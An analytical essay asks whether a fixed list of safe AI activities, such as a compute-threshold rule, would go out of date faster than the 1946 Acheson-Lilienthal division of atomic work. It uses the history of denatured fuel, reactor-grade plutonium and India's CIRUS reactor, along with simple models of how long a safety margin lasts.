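# Would a fixed list of safe AI activities go out of date faster than its nuclear counterpart?

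## The 1946 division of atomic work and the idea of an AI counterpart

In March 1946 five advisers to the US State Department proposed dividing all work on atomic energy into two classes. Nations and private firms would be free to do whatever the advisers judged safe, such as using radioactive substances in medicine. An international agency would own and run whatever they judged dangerous, including uranium mines and research on bombs. Their plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state whose committee had asked for it, and David Lilienthal, the public-power administrator who chaired the advisers. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, was the physicist among them.

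Eighty years later, the idea attracts people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI). Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, found the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons throughout government rhetoric, policy debate and press coverage. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Emery-Xu and colleagues, openly revives the 1946 concept of international control. An AI counterpart of the 1946 division would name some AI work that anybody may do and some that only an international body, or nobody, may do. But work that is harmless when somebody writes the list may not stay harmless, because computing gets cheaper and developers find better methods.

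### How a bomb gets its material

An atomic bomb works by fission. When a neutron, one of the particles that make up atomic nuclei, strikes a very heavy nucleus, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and more neutrons, which may split nearby nuclei. With enough suitable material in one place, this chain reaction grows fast enough to cause an explosion. Uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, so Barnard and colleagues treated it as the key to the whole field.

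Most uranium cannot be used in a bomb as mined. It is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element that differ in weight. More than 99 percent is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, and about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, which can. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Because isotopes of an element behave alike in chemical reactions, an enrichment plant has to sort them repeatedly by their slight difference in weight. In 1946 the United States did this at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, partly by gaseous diffusion. In this method, pumps force a uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, which the lighter molecules pass through slightly faster. The plants were huge and used enormous amounts of power.

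A bomb-maker can also use a nuclear reactor (then called a "pile"), which keeps a chain reaction going at a steady rate. Some of the neutrons inside it enter uranium-238 atoms and turn them into plutonium, which can also be used to make a bomb. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, a separation plant can dissolve the used fuel and extract the plutonium chemically. NuclearPolicy101's *Lecture 5 Part 1* (2021) covers this sequence in more detail. The American plants that made plutonium were at Hanford, in Washington State. Uranium-235 and plutonium are both called fissile material.

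Almost all of these steps have a peaceful use. A reactor that makes plutonium also produces heat that can run a power station, and the same ore is used for both power and bombs. The five advisers, officially called the Board of Consultants, had to solve the problem of this overlap.

### How developers train and run an AI model

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, inside a program that turns an input such as a question into an output. Developers find good values for the parameters by training. They feed the program a huge quantity of text in short pieces called tokens, and the program predicts each next token. After every batch of predictions an automatic procedure shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the errors smaller. All of this is arithmetic. Engineers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations), each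 of them a single addition or multiplication by a computer, and the total for a whole training run is the model's training compute. A common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

so a model with 10 billion parameters that trains on 200 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹¹, or 1.2 × 10²² FLOP.

Running the finished model is called inference. It takes roughly two FLOP per parameter for each token, or 20 billion FLOP per token for the same model. A single answer therefore uses very little compute compared with the training run. The total can still become large when millions of people use the model, or when it generates a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers.

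Critics of the nuclear comparison often object that AI is only software, with nothing physical to guard or weigh. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) accepts this for the trained model but not for the process of making one, which at the leading edge takes very expensive equipment and a great deal of energy. A large data centre resembles Oak Ridge in that respect, but its product is unlike plutonium because a trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

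### Why the board wanted a list, and its two tests

After studying the obvious approach of 1946 in some detail, the board concluded unanimously that it offered no prospect of security. Under that approach, nations would develop atomic energy and promise not to build bombs, and inspectors would check that they kept the promise. Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate that guarding against diversion at a single nationally run diffusion plant would take 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. A more basic problem was that lawful and unlawful work looked alike for much of the process, so an inspector would have to judge what the owner meant to do with the material.

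If only one international agency may carry out the dangerous steps, nobody has to judge motives. Any uranium mine the agency doesn't run is a warning sign from the day it opens, whatever its owner says it is for.

The board also considered giving the agency control of everything. In the chapter of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* on "safe" and "dangerous" activities, it argued that a total monopoly would be hard to live under and might in time undermine support for the whole scheme. The list of safe activities was meant to prevent this by leaving as much of the field as possible open to nations, universities and companies. Listing a dangerous activity as safe could therefore lead to a bomb, while classing a harmless one as dangerous would erode consent to the plan.

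The test for danger was broad. An activity counted as dangerous if it offered a solution to any one of the three major problems of making an atomic weapon:

- getting the raw materials,
- producing uranium-235 or plutonium in suitable quality and quantity,
- using that material to make the weapon.

Under the 1946 division, an activity counted as dangerous if it solved one of the problems of making a bomb, even if the operator lacked everything else a bomb requires. Mining was therefore dangerous, although no mine can produce a bomb by itself. An activity also counted as dangerous if subtle alterations to the installation would let it solve such a problem, so the dangerous category included a plant that made harmless material but could make bomb material after a minor change in its operation.

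The test for safety was much harder to pass. A safe activity had to be "physically incapable of contributing to the making of atomic weapons", even with minimal supervision and regardless of its operators' intentions.

To apply this to actual equipment, the board considered how much material was involved and whether it was denatured. An amount of material, or a rate of production, that was small compared with what a weapon needs was no cause for concern. Denaturing means mixing fissile material with another isotope of the same element, which makes it harder to use in a weapon but still usable as reactor fuel. An installation could count as safe if its material was both denatured and too little for a bomb, provided that it did not itself produce much suitable material. If the material was only denatured, or only too little for a bomb, the installation might still count as safe under some supervision.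 An installation with large amounts of material that was not, or not necessarily, denatured counted as dangerous. The board knew that a determined state could remove the denaturant in complex plants smaller than those at Oak Ridge or Hanford, and within a month the government's scientific advisers were warning the public not to rely too much on denaturing.

### The seven entries

The board gave three examples of safe work and four of dangerous work, and numbered them in one series.

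Entry 1 is the use of radioactive tracers. These are radioactive atoms that a doctor or chemist adds in small amounts to a body or a process to follow where a substance goes. The board called this perhaps the clearest case and could see no safety reason at all to limit it.

Entry 2 covers small research reactors that run on denatured fuel. Their power is too low to produce dangerous quantities of fissile material, but they give scientists very intense sources of radiation and can make radioactive substances that would decay on the way from a distant plant. Neither the quantity nor the quality of their fuel was significant for bombs. Barnard and colleagues thought that even someone who pooled the fuel of many such reactors would have no practical way to make a weapon. They expected a country might run a dozen or more.

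Entry 3 covers power reactors that run on denatured fuel and produce 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts, which the board called "more marginal". Such a reactor burns up its fissile material without making more, as long as it contains no additional uranium or thorium. The obvious way to cheat would be to replace some of the inert structure with uranium. To prevent this, the board suggested iron or lead parts that nobody could remove, a review of each design, and regular visits. To make a weapon from the fuel, a state would have to shut down the reactor, remove the radioactive waste products and the denaturant from the fuel, and build a weapons plant. The board guessed that this might take two or three years and would yield a small number of bombs.

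Taken strictly, entry 3 fails the board's own test, because a reactor whose fuel can become a bomb in two or three years is physically capable of contributing to one. The board accepted a delay and the likelihood that other nations would notice, because without this entry hardly any of the atomic power business would have been open to nations and firms.

The dangerous entries follow the steps of making a bomb. Entry 4 is the prospecting, mining and refining of uranium and, to a lesser extent, of thorium. Thorium cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself, but somebody who already has a fair amount of uranium can use thorium to breed more explosive material. Thorium was therefore controlled in case some uranium escaped control. Entry 5 is enrichment "by any methods now known to us", which limits the entry to methods known in 1946. Entry 6 covers the reactors that make plutonium and the separation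 plants that extract it. Entry 7 is research and development on atomic explosives. The board wanted the agency to do this research, because it thought a world in which nobody understood what such weapons could become would be dangerous in itself.

Two features of the list matter for anyone who wants to copy it. First, its entries are examples. The board introduced the dangerous activities as "among" those it would classify that way at the time, and it described the safe ones as parts of a larger field, so an unlisted activity would have had to be judged by the tests. Second, the safe activities depend on the dangerous ones. The denatured fuel for entries 2 and 3 could only come from plants under entries 5 and 6, and the board estimated that each kilowatt from a safe power reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous one, so roughly half of all atomic power would have stayed with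 the agency.

### A line that would not stay fixed

A static list divides activities in writing into permitted and restricted, with no procedure for changing the division. The board rejected that idea. Barnard and colleagues wrote that the line between dangerous and safe "will not stay fixed", and that only constant re-examination could give anyone confidence that it was in the right place. An agency unqualified to re-examine it, they added, would not deserve confidence. They expected that the line might shift "in either direction", so revision could lift restrictions as well as add them.

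This did not come from a belief that everything in the field was in flux. The board described two popular mistakes about atomic science. When the bomb first became public, many people thought that it rested on a few unchanging secrets. Once they learned how quickly methods had changed during the war, many swung to the view that no account of the field could hold for long, and the press attributed to one high official the prediction that atomic energy would soon come from common materials such as clay. The board put itself between the two. That a chain reaction needs uranium followed from well-tested physics, and they did not expect new discoveries to overturn it. Engineering was less settled. They thought that people would find cheaper and simpler ways to produce fissile material, and they said of the huge size and power demand of the Oak Ridge plants that it would quite probably last but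 was "not a law of nature". (The gas centrifuge, a far more compact machine, later bore out the caution.)

Even about the physics, the board made limited claims. It wanted arrangements with a reasonable prospect of holding for "the next decade or two", and enough flexibility to absorb change after that. It set aside fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers the sun, as something nobody could sustain on earth for the foreseeable future, but the United States set off a fusion explosion six years later, in 1952. The board's list would still have worked, because a fusion bomb needs a fission bomb to ignite it, and the board was right that a fission bomb needs uranium or plutonium.

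The agency, which the board called the Atomic Development Authority, would have been responsible for revising the line. It would have mined the world's uranium and thorium, run the enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, spread these plants among nations so that no country gained a decisive advantage by seizing those on its soil, and leased denatured fuel to licensed reactors elsewhere. It would also have done research on a large scale. The board insisted on this because it thought an agency that only policed would soon fall behind, since inspectors cannot look for a factory whose working principle they have never heard of. If another material proved usable for a bomb, the Authority had to be the first to know, and the line would then have to move.

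The procedure for moving the line between safe and dangerous activities was the least finished part of the plan. The board wanted the Authority's charter to define the areas that were clearly dangerous and those that seemed clearly safe, and it considered the rules for everything in between among the hardest parts of the charter to draft. It listed three bodies that might approve a change (the member nations, an organ of the United Nations such as the Security Council, or the Authority by administrative decision) but didn't say which changes each should handle. It also asked how the Authority could take back a safe activity from nations after a discovery had made it dangerous. It said only that it believed the problem was manageable. The Authority would have had some leverage, because it would have owned the fuel in every licensed reactor and set the terms of the lease.

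The plan never came into force. The US delegate Bernard Baruch took a modified version to the United Nations in June 1946, the Soviet Union answered with its own proposal, and the talks had failed by the end of the year (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). Later rules divided the work differently. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons may mine and enrich uranium themselves, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they keep their commitments.

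So the seven entries were never tested as law. One can still compare them with what became technically possible after March 1946, but that means judging the list without its agency, and the board never proposed such a list.

### The question for AI

The closest written proposal to an AI counterpart is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) would limit the scale of training by FLOP and verify the limit by tracking AI chips and their use. MIRI suggests monitoring from 10²² FLOP and a strict ceiling at 10²⁴. The 10-billion-parameter model in the example above would be just over the monitoring threshold. Such a limit would allow smaller training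 runs for the same reason that low-power research reactors were considered tolerable in 1946, which is that their scale was considered too small to be dangerous.

The parallel is open to dispute. Zaidi and Dafoe list several differences that count against it: private companies do most AI development, the barriers to entry are lower than for nuclear technology, and AI is already used across the economy, whereas atomic energy in the 1940s had few sites and uncertain commercial value. Some critics add that nuclear technology had hard lines between peaceful and dangerous uses and that AI has none. But according to RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, most proliferation crises have centered on opposing views of where the line was.

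A more serious difference is that the 1946 board could base its list on uranium, and had physical grounds for thinking that this basis would last, whereas nobody has found a comparable constant for AI. The amount of computation that a dangerous capability requires depends on developers' methods, which improve. Scher and colleagues think that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they concede that advances in AI capabilities or development methods could weaken it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also finds it unclear which conditions should decide when governments relax such limits.

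The questions are how soon a fixed list of safe AI activities would stop matching the danger, whether that would happen sooner than it would have for the seven entries of 1946, and whether every such boundary needs a procedure for moving it.

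## What it means for a list of safe activities to go out of date

An entry on a static list ages, or goes out of date, when it classified an activity correctly at the time it was written, its wording has not changed, and a later change in what people are technically able to do has made the classification wrong. Whether a classification is correct depends on the purpose of the list. The 1946 board wanted to leave nations free to do anything that could not contribute to a bomb, so a safe entry would have aged once someone could get closer to a bomb by doing what the entry allowed.

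Lawyers have met the same problem with railways, radio and the internet. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) uses the invented example of a law that bans vehicles from a park to keep noise and fumes away from visitors. Later, someone builds a silent, clean car that bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits, and someone else builds a noisy one that flies over the park. The unchanged law bans the harmless car but may not apply to the noisy one. Barbed wire is a real example. Some American states wanted to let cattle roam, so they allowed farmers to claim for damage by cattle only if they had fenced their land. Once barbed wire made it cheap to fence large tracts, these laws no longer kept the range open.

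### What does not count as ageing

Some entries are wrong from the start. Bennett Moses points out that rule-makers often accept a poor fit deliberately, to get a rule that is clear or quick to agree on. The 1946 entry for power reactors, which failed the board's own test, was such a compromise. Other errors are honest mistakes. If chemists find that a substance on a safe list was always poisonous, somebody has to correct the list, but the substance hasn't become more dangerous. Much of the revision for AI may be of this kind. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, note that regulators set limits cautiously because they aren't sure which models are risky, and that better knowledge may allow them to raise a limit.

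Bad enforcement is also different from ageing. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, is particularly concerned about smuggled chips, because there may be no record of where they are. Such chips can defeat even a well-placed limit on training. The distinction is harder to draw when new technology helps people hide violations. Bennett Moses reports that people also call a law obsolete when new technology has made it too difficult to enforce, as with drugs in sport that no test can detect. For a list of safe and dangerous work, it helps to ask what its authors relied on. If inspectors overlook a plant the size of Oak Ridge, they have enforced the list badly. If the same work later fits into a small building that a competent inspector could easily miss, the list has aged, because its authors relied on dangerous work being easy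 to see.

Finally, a line does not go out of date merely because nobody adopted it or a government withdrew it. The 1946 plan failed in negotiation. California's governor vetoed a bill with a threshold of $100 million in training costs, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, which set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, was in force for little more than a year before his successor rescinded it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) mentions both, but neither the veto nor the rescission is evidence about where the line should have been.

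### The feasibility date and the diffusion date

An entry's feasibility date is when it first becomes technically possible to do something dangerous within an activity listed as safe, or to do a restricted activity on a scale small enough to conceal. Barnett gives two corresponding conditions for limits on AI training. A limit works only while both hold, meaning that models people can train below the threshold remain harmless and advanced models still need large clusters of chips that governments can monitor.

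The diffusion date is when actors beyond the original leaders gain the same capability. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain the gap between leaders and followers by imagining a company that spends heavily on compute, a second actor with a moderate budget, and an individual. Their budgets stay the same while chips get cheaper and training methods improve. The company reaches a new capability first, the second actor reaches it later, and the individual reaches it last, by which time the company can do a great deal more. Costs can fall quickly: training a program to label pictures with 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test collection, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

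The feasibility date for the list comes when somebody can get the capability from a training run below the threshold. If the company's first success took a run above the threshold, the list restricted that run and the entry was still working. Better algorithms bring the feasibility date closer because they reduce the number of operations that the capability requires. Cheaper chips do not change that number, as Heim and Koessler stress. They let more people afford a run of a given size, so they mainly bring the diffusion date closer. More powerful chips also make runs easier to conceal, because they fit a larger run into a smaller room. MIRI calculates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a type that AI companies use for training, would reach its monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week.

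The interval between the two dates can be long or very short. Pilz and colleagues first assume that everybody learns of new methods at the same time and uses only models they have trained themselves, then drop both assumptions. Leading companies have become more secretive, which slows the spread of new methods. OpenAI published the architecture and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. The interval can also shrink, because a company may publish a model's parameters, or a thief may steal them, and others then have the capability without paying for the training.

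Neither date depends on anybody having caused harm. The board's 1946 test did not depend on the intentions of the people doing the work, so an entry can fail it even if everybody behaves well. An entry may also fail without anyone noticing at the time. Pilz and colleagues warn that developers may overlook a dangerous capability until the model is in wide use, so several years without a known incident are weak evidence that a list is still accurate. A comparison between nuclear technology and AI also has to use the same event for both. Counting from 1946 to the first actual misuse of nuclear technology, but stopping the count for AI when misuse first becomes possible, would bias the comparison toward finding that AI lists go out of date faster.

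### Kinds of entry and kinds of error

Suppose a list allows anyone to build translation software but forbids anyone to train a model with more than 10²³ FLOP. The translation rule is a categorical entry because it names a kind of activity, while the FLOP rule is a threshold entry because a number defines it.

Some years later, the best translation software is a general-purpose model that can also plan a cyberattack. Anyone may still build it because it translates, so the translation rule has become under-inclusive, meaning that it fails to restrict something that is now dangerous. Meanwhile, hospitals have started to train models on so many X-rays that the runs exceed 10²³ FLOP, although the models can only read X-rays. For these hospitals, the FLOP rule has become over-inclusive because it restricts something harmless. The FLOP rule could also have become under-inclusive, if a dangerous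 model had come to need only 10²² FLOP.

A list has some error of both kinds from the first day. Bommasani and colleagues observe that most risks vary continuously while a threshold divides them at one point, and nobody believes that a model becomes dangerous at exactly 10²³ operations. Going out of date means that this error grows. For a threshold entry, the growth tends to be gradual, so people can measure it and to some extent predict it. A categorical entry can be sound for decades and then fail because of a single discovery, or because an old name has come to cover a new thing.

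*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that lists of controlled technology go out of date by becoming either too strict or too lax. Its example of a control that is too strict is one on an item that anybody can buy on the open market. This differs slightly from over-inclusion, because the item may be as dangerous as ever even though restricting it has become useless.

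### Two clocks for a compute threshold

The passage of time can be a reason to lower or raise a compute threshold, depending on what the rule is for.

If a compute threshold is meant to keep people from reaching a fixed dangerous capability, it has to fall over time. Better algorithms reach the same capability with less compute, so a training run of a size that was once harmless may later be dangerous. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes requiring developers to get approval for the most advanced models, discusses this as "compute threshold decay".

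If the purpose is to cover only the leading models, the compute threshold has to rise, because the largest training runs keep growing. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones, and presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Heim and Koessler read this as a reference to whichever models are leading at the time, which would mean that the threshold should move with them. About 30 publicly available models were above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025, and Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. In their median forecast, a rule for all models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would cover 14 to 16 new models a year. They extrapolated from data for 2017 to 2023 and from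 a database that includes only notable models, so the totals are rough and more likely too low than too high. These limitations have less effect on the contrast between a growing total under a fixed threshold and a steady yearly count under a relative one.

The two purposes soon require very different thresholds. For example, a threshold might start at 10²⁵ FLOP, with better algorithms halving the compute needed for a given capability every year and the largest training runs growing fourfold every year. After three years, the threshold would need to fall by a factor of 8, to 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP, to track the same capability, but rise by a factor of 64, to 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, to track the leading models. These numbers differ by a factor of 512, so a regulator could not use one threshold for both purposes.

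As compute gets cheaper, more and smaller organisations can afford a training run above any fixed compute threshold, and the authority that checks them has more work. Heim and Koessler accept this as a possible reason to raise a threshold, but they add that a regulator who does so for this reason accepts more risk, because the models just below the new threshold are no safer than before.

A list of safe activities goes out of date as the activities on it become able to produce more capable AI. The list tells people what they may do without supervision, and an activity does not become safe because someone else is doing something bigger. If the permitted amount of compute rose with the largest training runs, the list would allow more dangerous work every year.

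### How long a safety margin lasts

Drafters can prepare for better algorithms by setting a list's threshold well below the level at which they think danger begins. The safety margin, M, is that level divided by the threshold. If runs become dangerous at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the list permits runs up to 10²⁴, then M is 8. MIRI defends the low limits in its draft treaty partly on this ground, as "a buffer against algorithmic progress".

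Let g be the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. After t years the danger point has fallen by a factor of gᵗ. It reaches the threshold when gᵗ = M, and solving for t gives

years until the margin is gone = ln M / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. With M = 8 and g = 2, the danger point is 8 times the threshold at the start, 4 times after one year, twice after two years and level with it after three. That is the feasibility date of the entry.

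Because the time a margin lasts grows with its logarithm, raising the margin from 8 to 64 only doubles that time, from three years to six when g is 2. A margin of 64 also forbids a great deal of harmless work. If g were 4, a margin of 8 would last a year and a half.

The formula assumes g is constant. Published estimates of g differ widely (the ones Barnett cites run from 3 to 60), and a new way of building models could use up a margin in one step. Policy can also change g. Both MIRI and Barnett want governments to restrict research into more efficient methods as well as training, and Barnett thinks some such restriction would probably be needed to hold AI back for more than a few months.

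The formula also assumes that the list's authors know where danger begins, which they don't, and any error changes the date. If danger begins at half the level they believed, M is 4 and the margin lasts two years instead of three. If it begins at half the threshold itself, M is 0.5 and the formula gives minus one year, which means the danger point had passed the threshold a year before it was set and the entry was wrong from the start. The danger of a given capability may also change. Heim and Koessler argue that society may learn to defend itself, in which case a threshold can come down more slowly than algorithms improve, or stay where it is.

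The most questionable assumption is that only training compute matters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several ways to get a more capable model without another large training run. Developers can let a finished model compute for longer before it answers, train a small model to imitate a large one, or fine-tune an existing model (train it a little further for a new purpose), typically for less than 1 percent of the original compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after the main training run can help as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. If a new technique worth a factor of 5 appeared the day after the list came into force, a margin of 8 would shrink to 1.6 and last about eight months. A technique worth a factor of 20 would eliminate the margin. Barnett adds, somewhat reassuringly, that running a model long enough to make it dangerous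 may itself take a large cluster, which governments would already be monitoring.

A compute threshold that suits language models may have no margin for specialised models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, according to Pilz and colleagues, a thousandth of what the language model GPT-3 took in the same period. They think similar tools could matter for the design of biological weapons.

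A categorical entry has no M or g, so nobody can calculate in advance how long it will last. One can only look for the year it failed. Most of the 1946 entries are categorical.

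## Denatured fuel and reactors under test

Two of the three activities the board listed as safe, research reactors and power reactors, depended on denatured fuel, so a failure of denaturing would have undermined both entries. The State Department published the plan on 28 March 1946, and the public soon read more into denaturing than the board had written. Time magazine called the board's brief remarks on it the "heart & soul" of the plan. Hardly any readers could check those remarks, because the technical facts were secret.

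### The statement of 9 April 1946

General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, called together a group of its leading scientists to settle the matter. On 9 April the State Department (1946) released a statement signed by twelve of them. Two of the signers, Oppenheimer and C. A. Thomas of the chemical company Monsanto, had sat on the board that wrote the list.

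The twelve scientists wrote that a control system based only on denaturing could not provide adequate safety, and that the board had never claimed it could. To reverse denaturing, a state would need separation plants of the same general type as those at Oak Ridge, though smaller. Building them and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. A state that already had such plants would need only some months. The scientists thought it "unwise to rely on denaturing" for even a one-year delay without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed.

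Nothing had gone out of date, because nobody had learned to do anything new in the twelve days since publication. Most of the statement was clarification, because the board had already written that a state could remove the denaturant and that future developments might make denatured material usable. It had even given denaturing as an example of why the line between safe and dangerous had to be re-examined constantly.

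In March the board had written that no method then known could turn denatured material into "effective atomic explosives" without first removing the denaturant. In April the scientists went further, writing that denaturing would in some cases not completely rule out a weapon, but would make it much less effective. The two statements are consistent only if "effective" in the March version excludes these weaker weapons. A government that read the March version would probably have concluded that no bomb could be made from denatured fuel without a separation plant, an impression the April version corrected.

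*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021), a set of lecture notes from Nuclear Policy 101, treats the episode as showing that the line moves when scientists learn more. But according to the same notes, several of the board's advisers already knew in 1946 that denaturing couldn't guarantee safety. If so, the scientists' understanding had not changed, only what they were allowed or willing to tell the public. Bernard Baruch made a similar point when he presented the American proposal to the United Nations that June, saying that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing.

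For a fixed list, the scientists' condition about existing plants matters more than their estimate of one to three years. Under the board's plan, the international agency would have owned every enrichment plant, which would have given other countries some assurance that nobody could quickly reverse denaturing. Without the agency, the delay falls from years to months once a country has a suitable plant of its own, even if the fuel still matches the board's description. The gas centrifuge later made such plants much easier to build and hide.

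### Plutonium from power stations

Plutonium can be denatured too, but the risk that somebody might remove the denaturant was not the only difficulty. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium turns into heavier isotopes, which are troublesome in a weapon. Producers of weapons material therefore take the fuel out early. Power companies leave it in for much longer, which produces a mixture called reactor-grade plutonium. According to Nuclear Policy 101, the 1946 authors at first thought the heavier isotopes would make this plutonium useless for bombs.

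The United States tested this idea in 1962. According to the Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium*, American scientists used reactor-grade plutonium, supplied by Britain, in an underground explosion in Nevada. The test confirmed that the material could be used in a nuclear explosive. The government kept this secret until July 1977. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released further details in June 1994, as part of a wider disclosure described in *New details on nuclear weapons program bared*.

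Other officials and analysts had begun to say so in public shortly before the 1977 declassification. *Findings on Plutonium* (Edwards, 1998) collects several of their statements. In a speech reprinted in February 1977, Victor Gilinsky, a member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, rejected as untrue the old and recently revived notion that reactor-grade plutonium was unsuitable for weapons. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter found it surprising that faith in denatured plutonium, "however plausible initially", had lasted more than three decades.

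The National Academy of Sciences' *Management and Disposition of Excess Weapons Plutonium* later concluded that virtually any combination of plutonium isotopes can be used in a weapon, although some are less convenient and efficient than others. The Department of Energy used the same wording in a 1997 assessment, which Edwards excerpts, so the two documents shouldn't count as independent findings. The department added that every state with plutonium weapons had so far chosen to produce weapons-grade material for them.

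DeVolpi disagrees with the official view and regards reactor-grade plutonium from heavily used fuel as "effectively demilitarized" for practical purposes. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a weapon. DeVolpi asks whether the material suits weapons of military quality, while the official statements address whether it can be used in a nuclear weapon at all. States' choices support him to some extent. But they don't justify the 1946 entry, because the board required a safe activity to be physically incapable of contributing to a bomb, and a material that armies dislike can still contribute to one.

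It is harder to date the entry's failure. Nuclear Policy 101 reports that weapon designers had proposed ways around the problem before the first atomic test in 1945, and that tests in the late 1940s proved these ideas. By that account, the entry on denatured plutonium failed within about three years of the list. If only the 1962 explosion counts as proof, the entry lasted 16 years. An outsider who relied on official disclosures would have thought it sound for 31 years.

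It is fairer to say that this part of the list aged very quickly than that it was wrong from the start. Some of the ideas that defeated the entry were older than the list, but until they were tested they did not amount to an ability. The board had also limited its claim to methods known at the time, which allowed for the entry going out of date.

Few of the power reactors that countries built match the reactor in the 1946 entry. The board had in mind a reactor that used up its fissile material without making more. Most power reactors run on slightly enriched uranium. This fuel is denatured in the sense that it is mainly uranium-238, but the reactor turns some of that uranium-238 into plutonium. Under the board's criteria, an installation was safe only if it did not make large quantities of material suitable for bombs, so an ordinary power reactor could pass only as long as people believed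 its plutonium was unsuitable for bombs.

Even then, a state with a power reactor does not have plutonium ready for use in a weapon. A 1977 study by the Nuclear Energy Policy Study Group, also in Edwards's collection, pointed out that the plutonium in used fuel is mixed with highly radioactive waste and that a state must first separate it. The study called this "a gap still to be closed". The 1946 list would have kept the gap open by reserving separation plants for the international agency, whereas later rules allowed countries to run them. So a power reactor could be fairly safe under the full 1946 division but much less safe if a government copied only the entry that permitted it.

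### India's research reactor

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it described as peaceful. Most of the plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had agreed to provide in 1955, as the Nuclear Museum recounts. The United States supplied the heavy water that the reactor needed to run under Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. CIRUS started up in 1960.

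The board's 1946 safe list included only small research reactors that used denatured fuel and ran at a power level too low to produce dangerous quantities of fissile material. CIRUS, the reactor behind the Indian test, ran on natural uranium, which one might call denatured because it contains so little uranium-235. But the reactor failed the condition on production. The 1977 study group described it as a large research reactor that could yield enough plutonium each year for one or a few weapons. CIRUS therefore falls under the board's dangerous entry for plutonium-making reactors, so the Indian test was not a failure of the safe entry. India also had to separate the plutonium in its own plant, and the 1946 plan would have reserved that work for the agency too.

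The rules that did apply to CIRUS depended on India's intentions. Under its agreement with Canada, quoted by Abraham and Ramana, India had to ensure that the reactor and its products were used for "peaceful purposes only". The National Security Archive, an American research organisation that publishes declassified documents, describes the agreement's safeguards as minimal and reports that India insisted on its freedom to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, including explosives. In 1970 American officials told India that they would not count plutonium for a peaceful explosion as a permitted use, but India read the agreement differently.

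The 1946 board had tried to avoid this kind of dispute over motives. Gilinsky complained in 1977 that a country could by then come "arbitrarily close to going nuclear" with American materials without breaking any agreement. India's test is therefore evidence that later rules were looser than the 1946 list, but only weak evidence that the list went out of date.

Still, the case exposes a weakness in the entry, because the board never said how many kilowatts a "small" reactor might have. With no agency to interpret the word, a supplier could have put a reactor like CIRUS on the safe side because its purpose was research. The number of reactors also matters. Nuclear Policy 101 estimates that a small research reactor might need ten years or more to make enough plutonium for one weapon. If each took ten years, a dozen together would make that much in about ten months. The board had considered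 pooled fuel, but it did not discuss the plutonium that many small reactors would make over time. A separation plant would still have been necessary, so this weakness too depends on what happens to the dangerous half of the list.

### The 20 percent line

The board never gave a figure for how much uranium-235 denatured fuel could contain. One became necessary in 1954, when the United States was preparing to export research reactors. Government policy required that their fuel be "of less than weapons grade", but nobody had officially defined the phrase. In *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, Brown and Glaser traced the definition to a memorandum by Lawrence Hafstad, the director of reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission.

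More highly enriched fuel makes a research reactor more compact and useful, but it is also closer to bomb material, so Hafstad had to balance the two. He judged uranium with up to 10 percent uranium-235 to be safe in any amount. He would also allow between 10 and 20 percent if the total held by any one country stayed below a cap. Brown and Glaser infer that he chose 20 percent because a lower limit would have reduced performance too much, and that he included the cap to offset the added risk. Like the 1946 criteria, his limits depended on both the quality and the quantity of the material.

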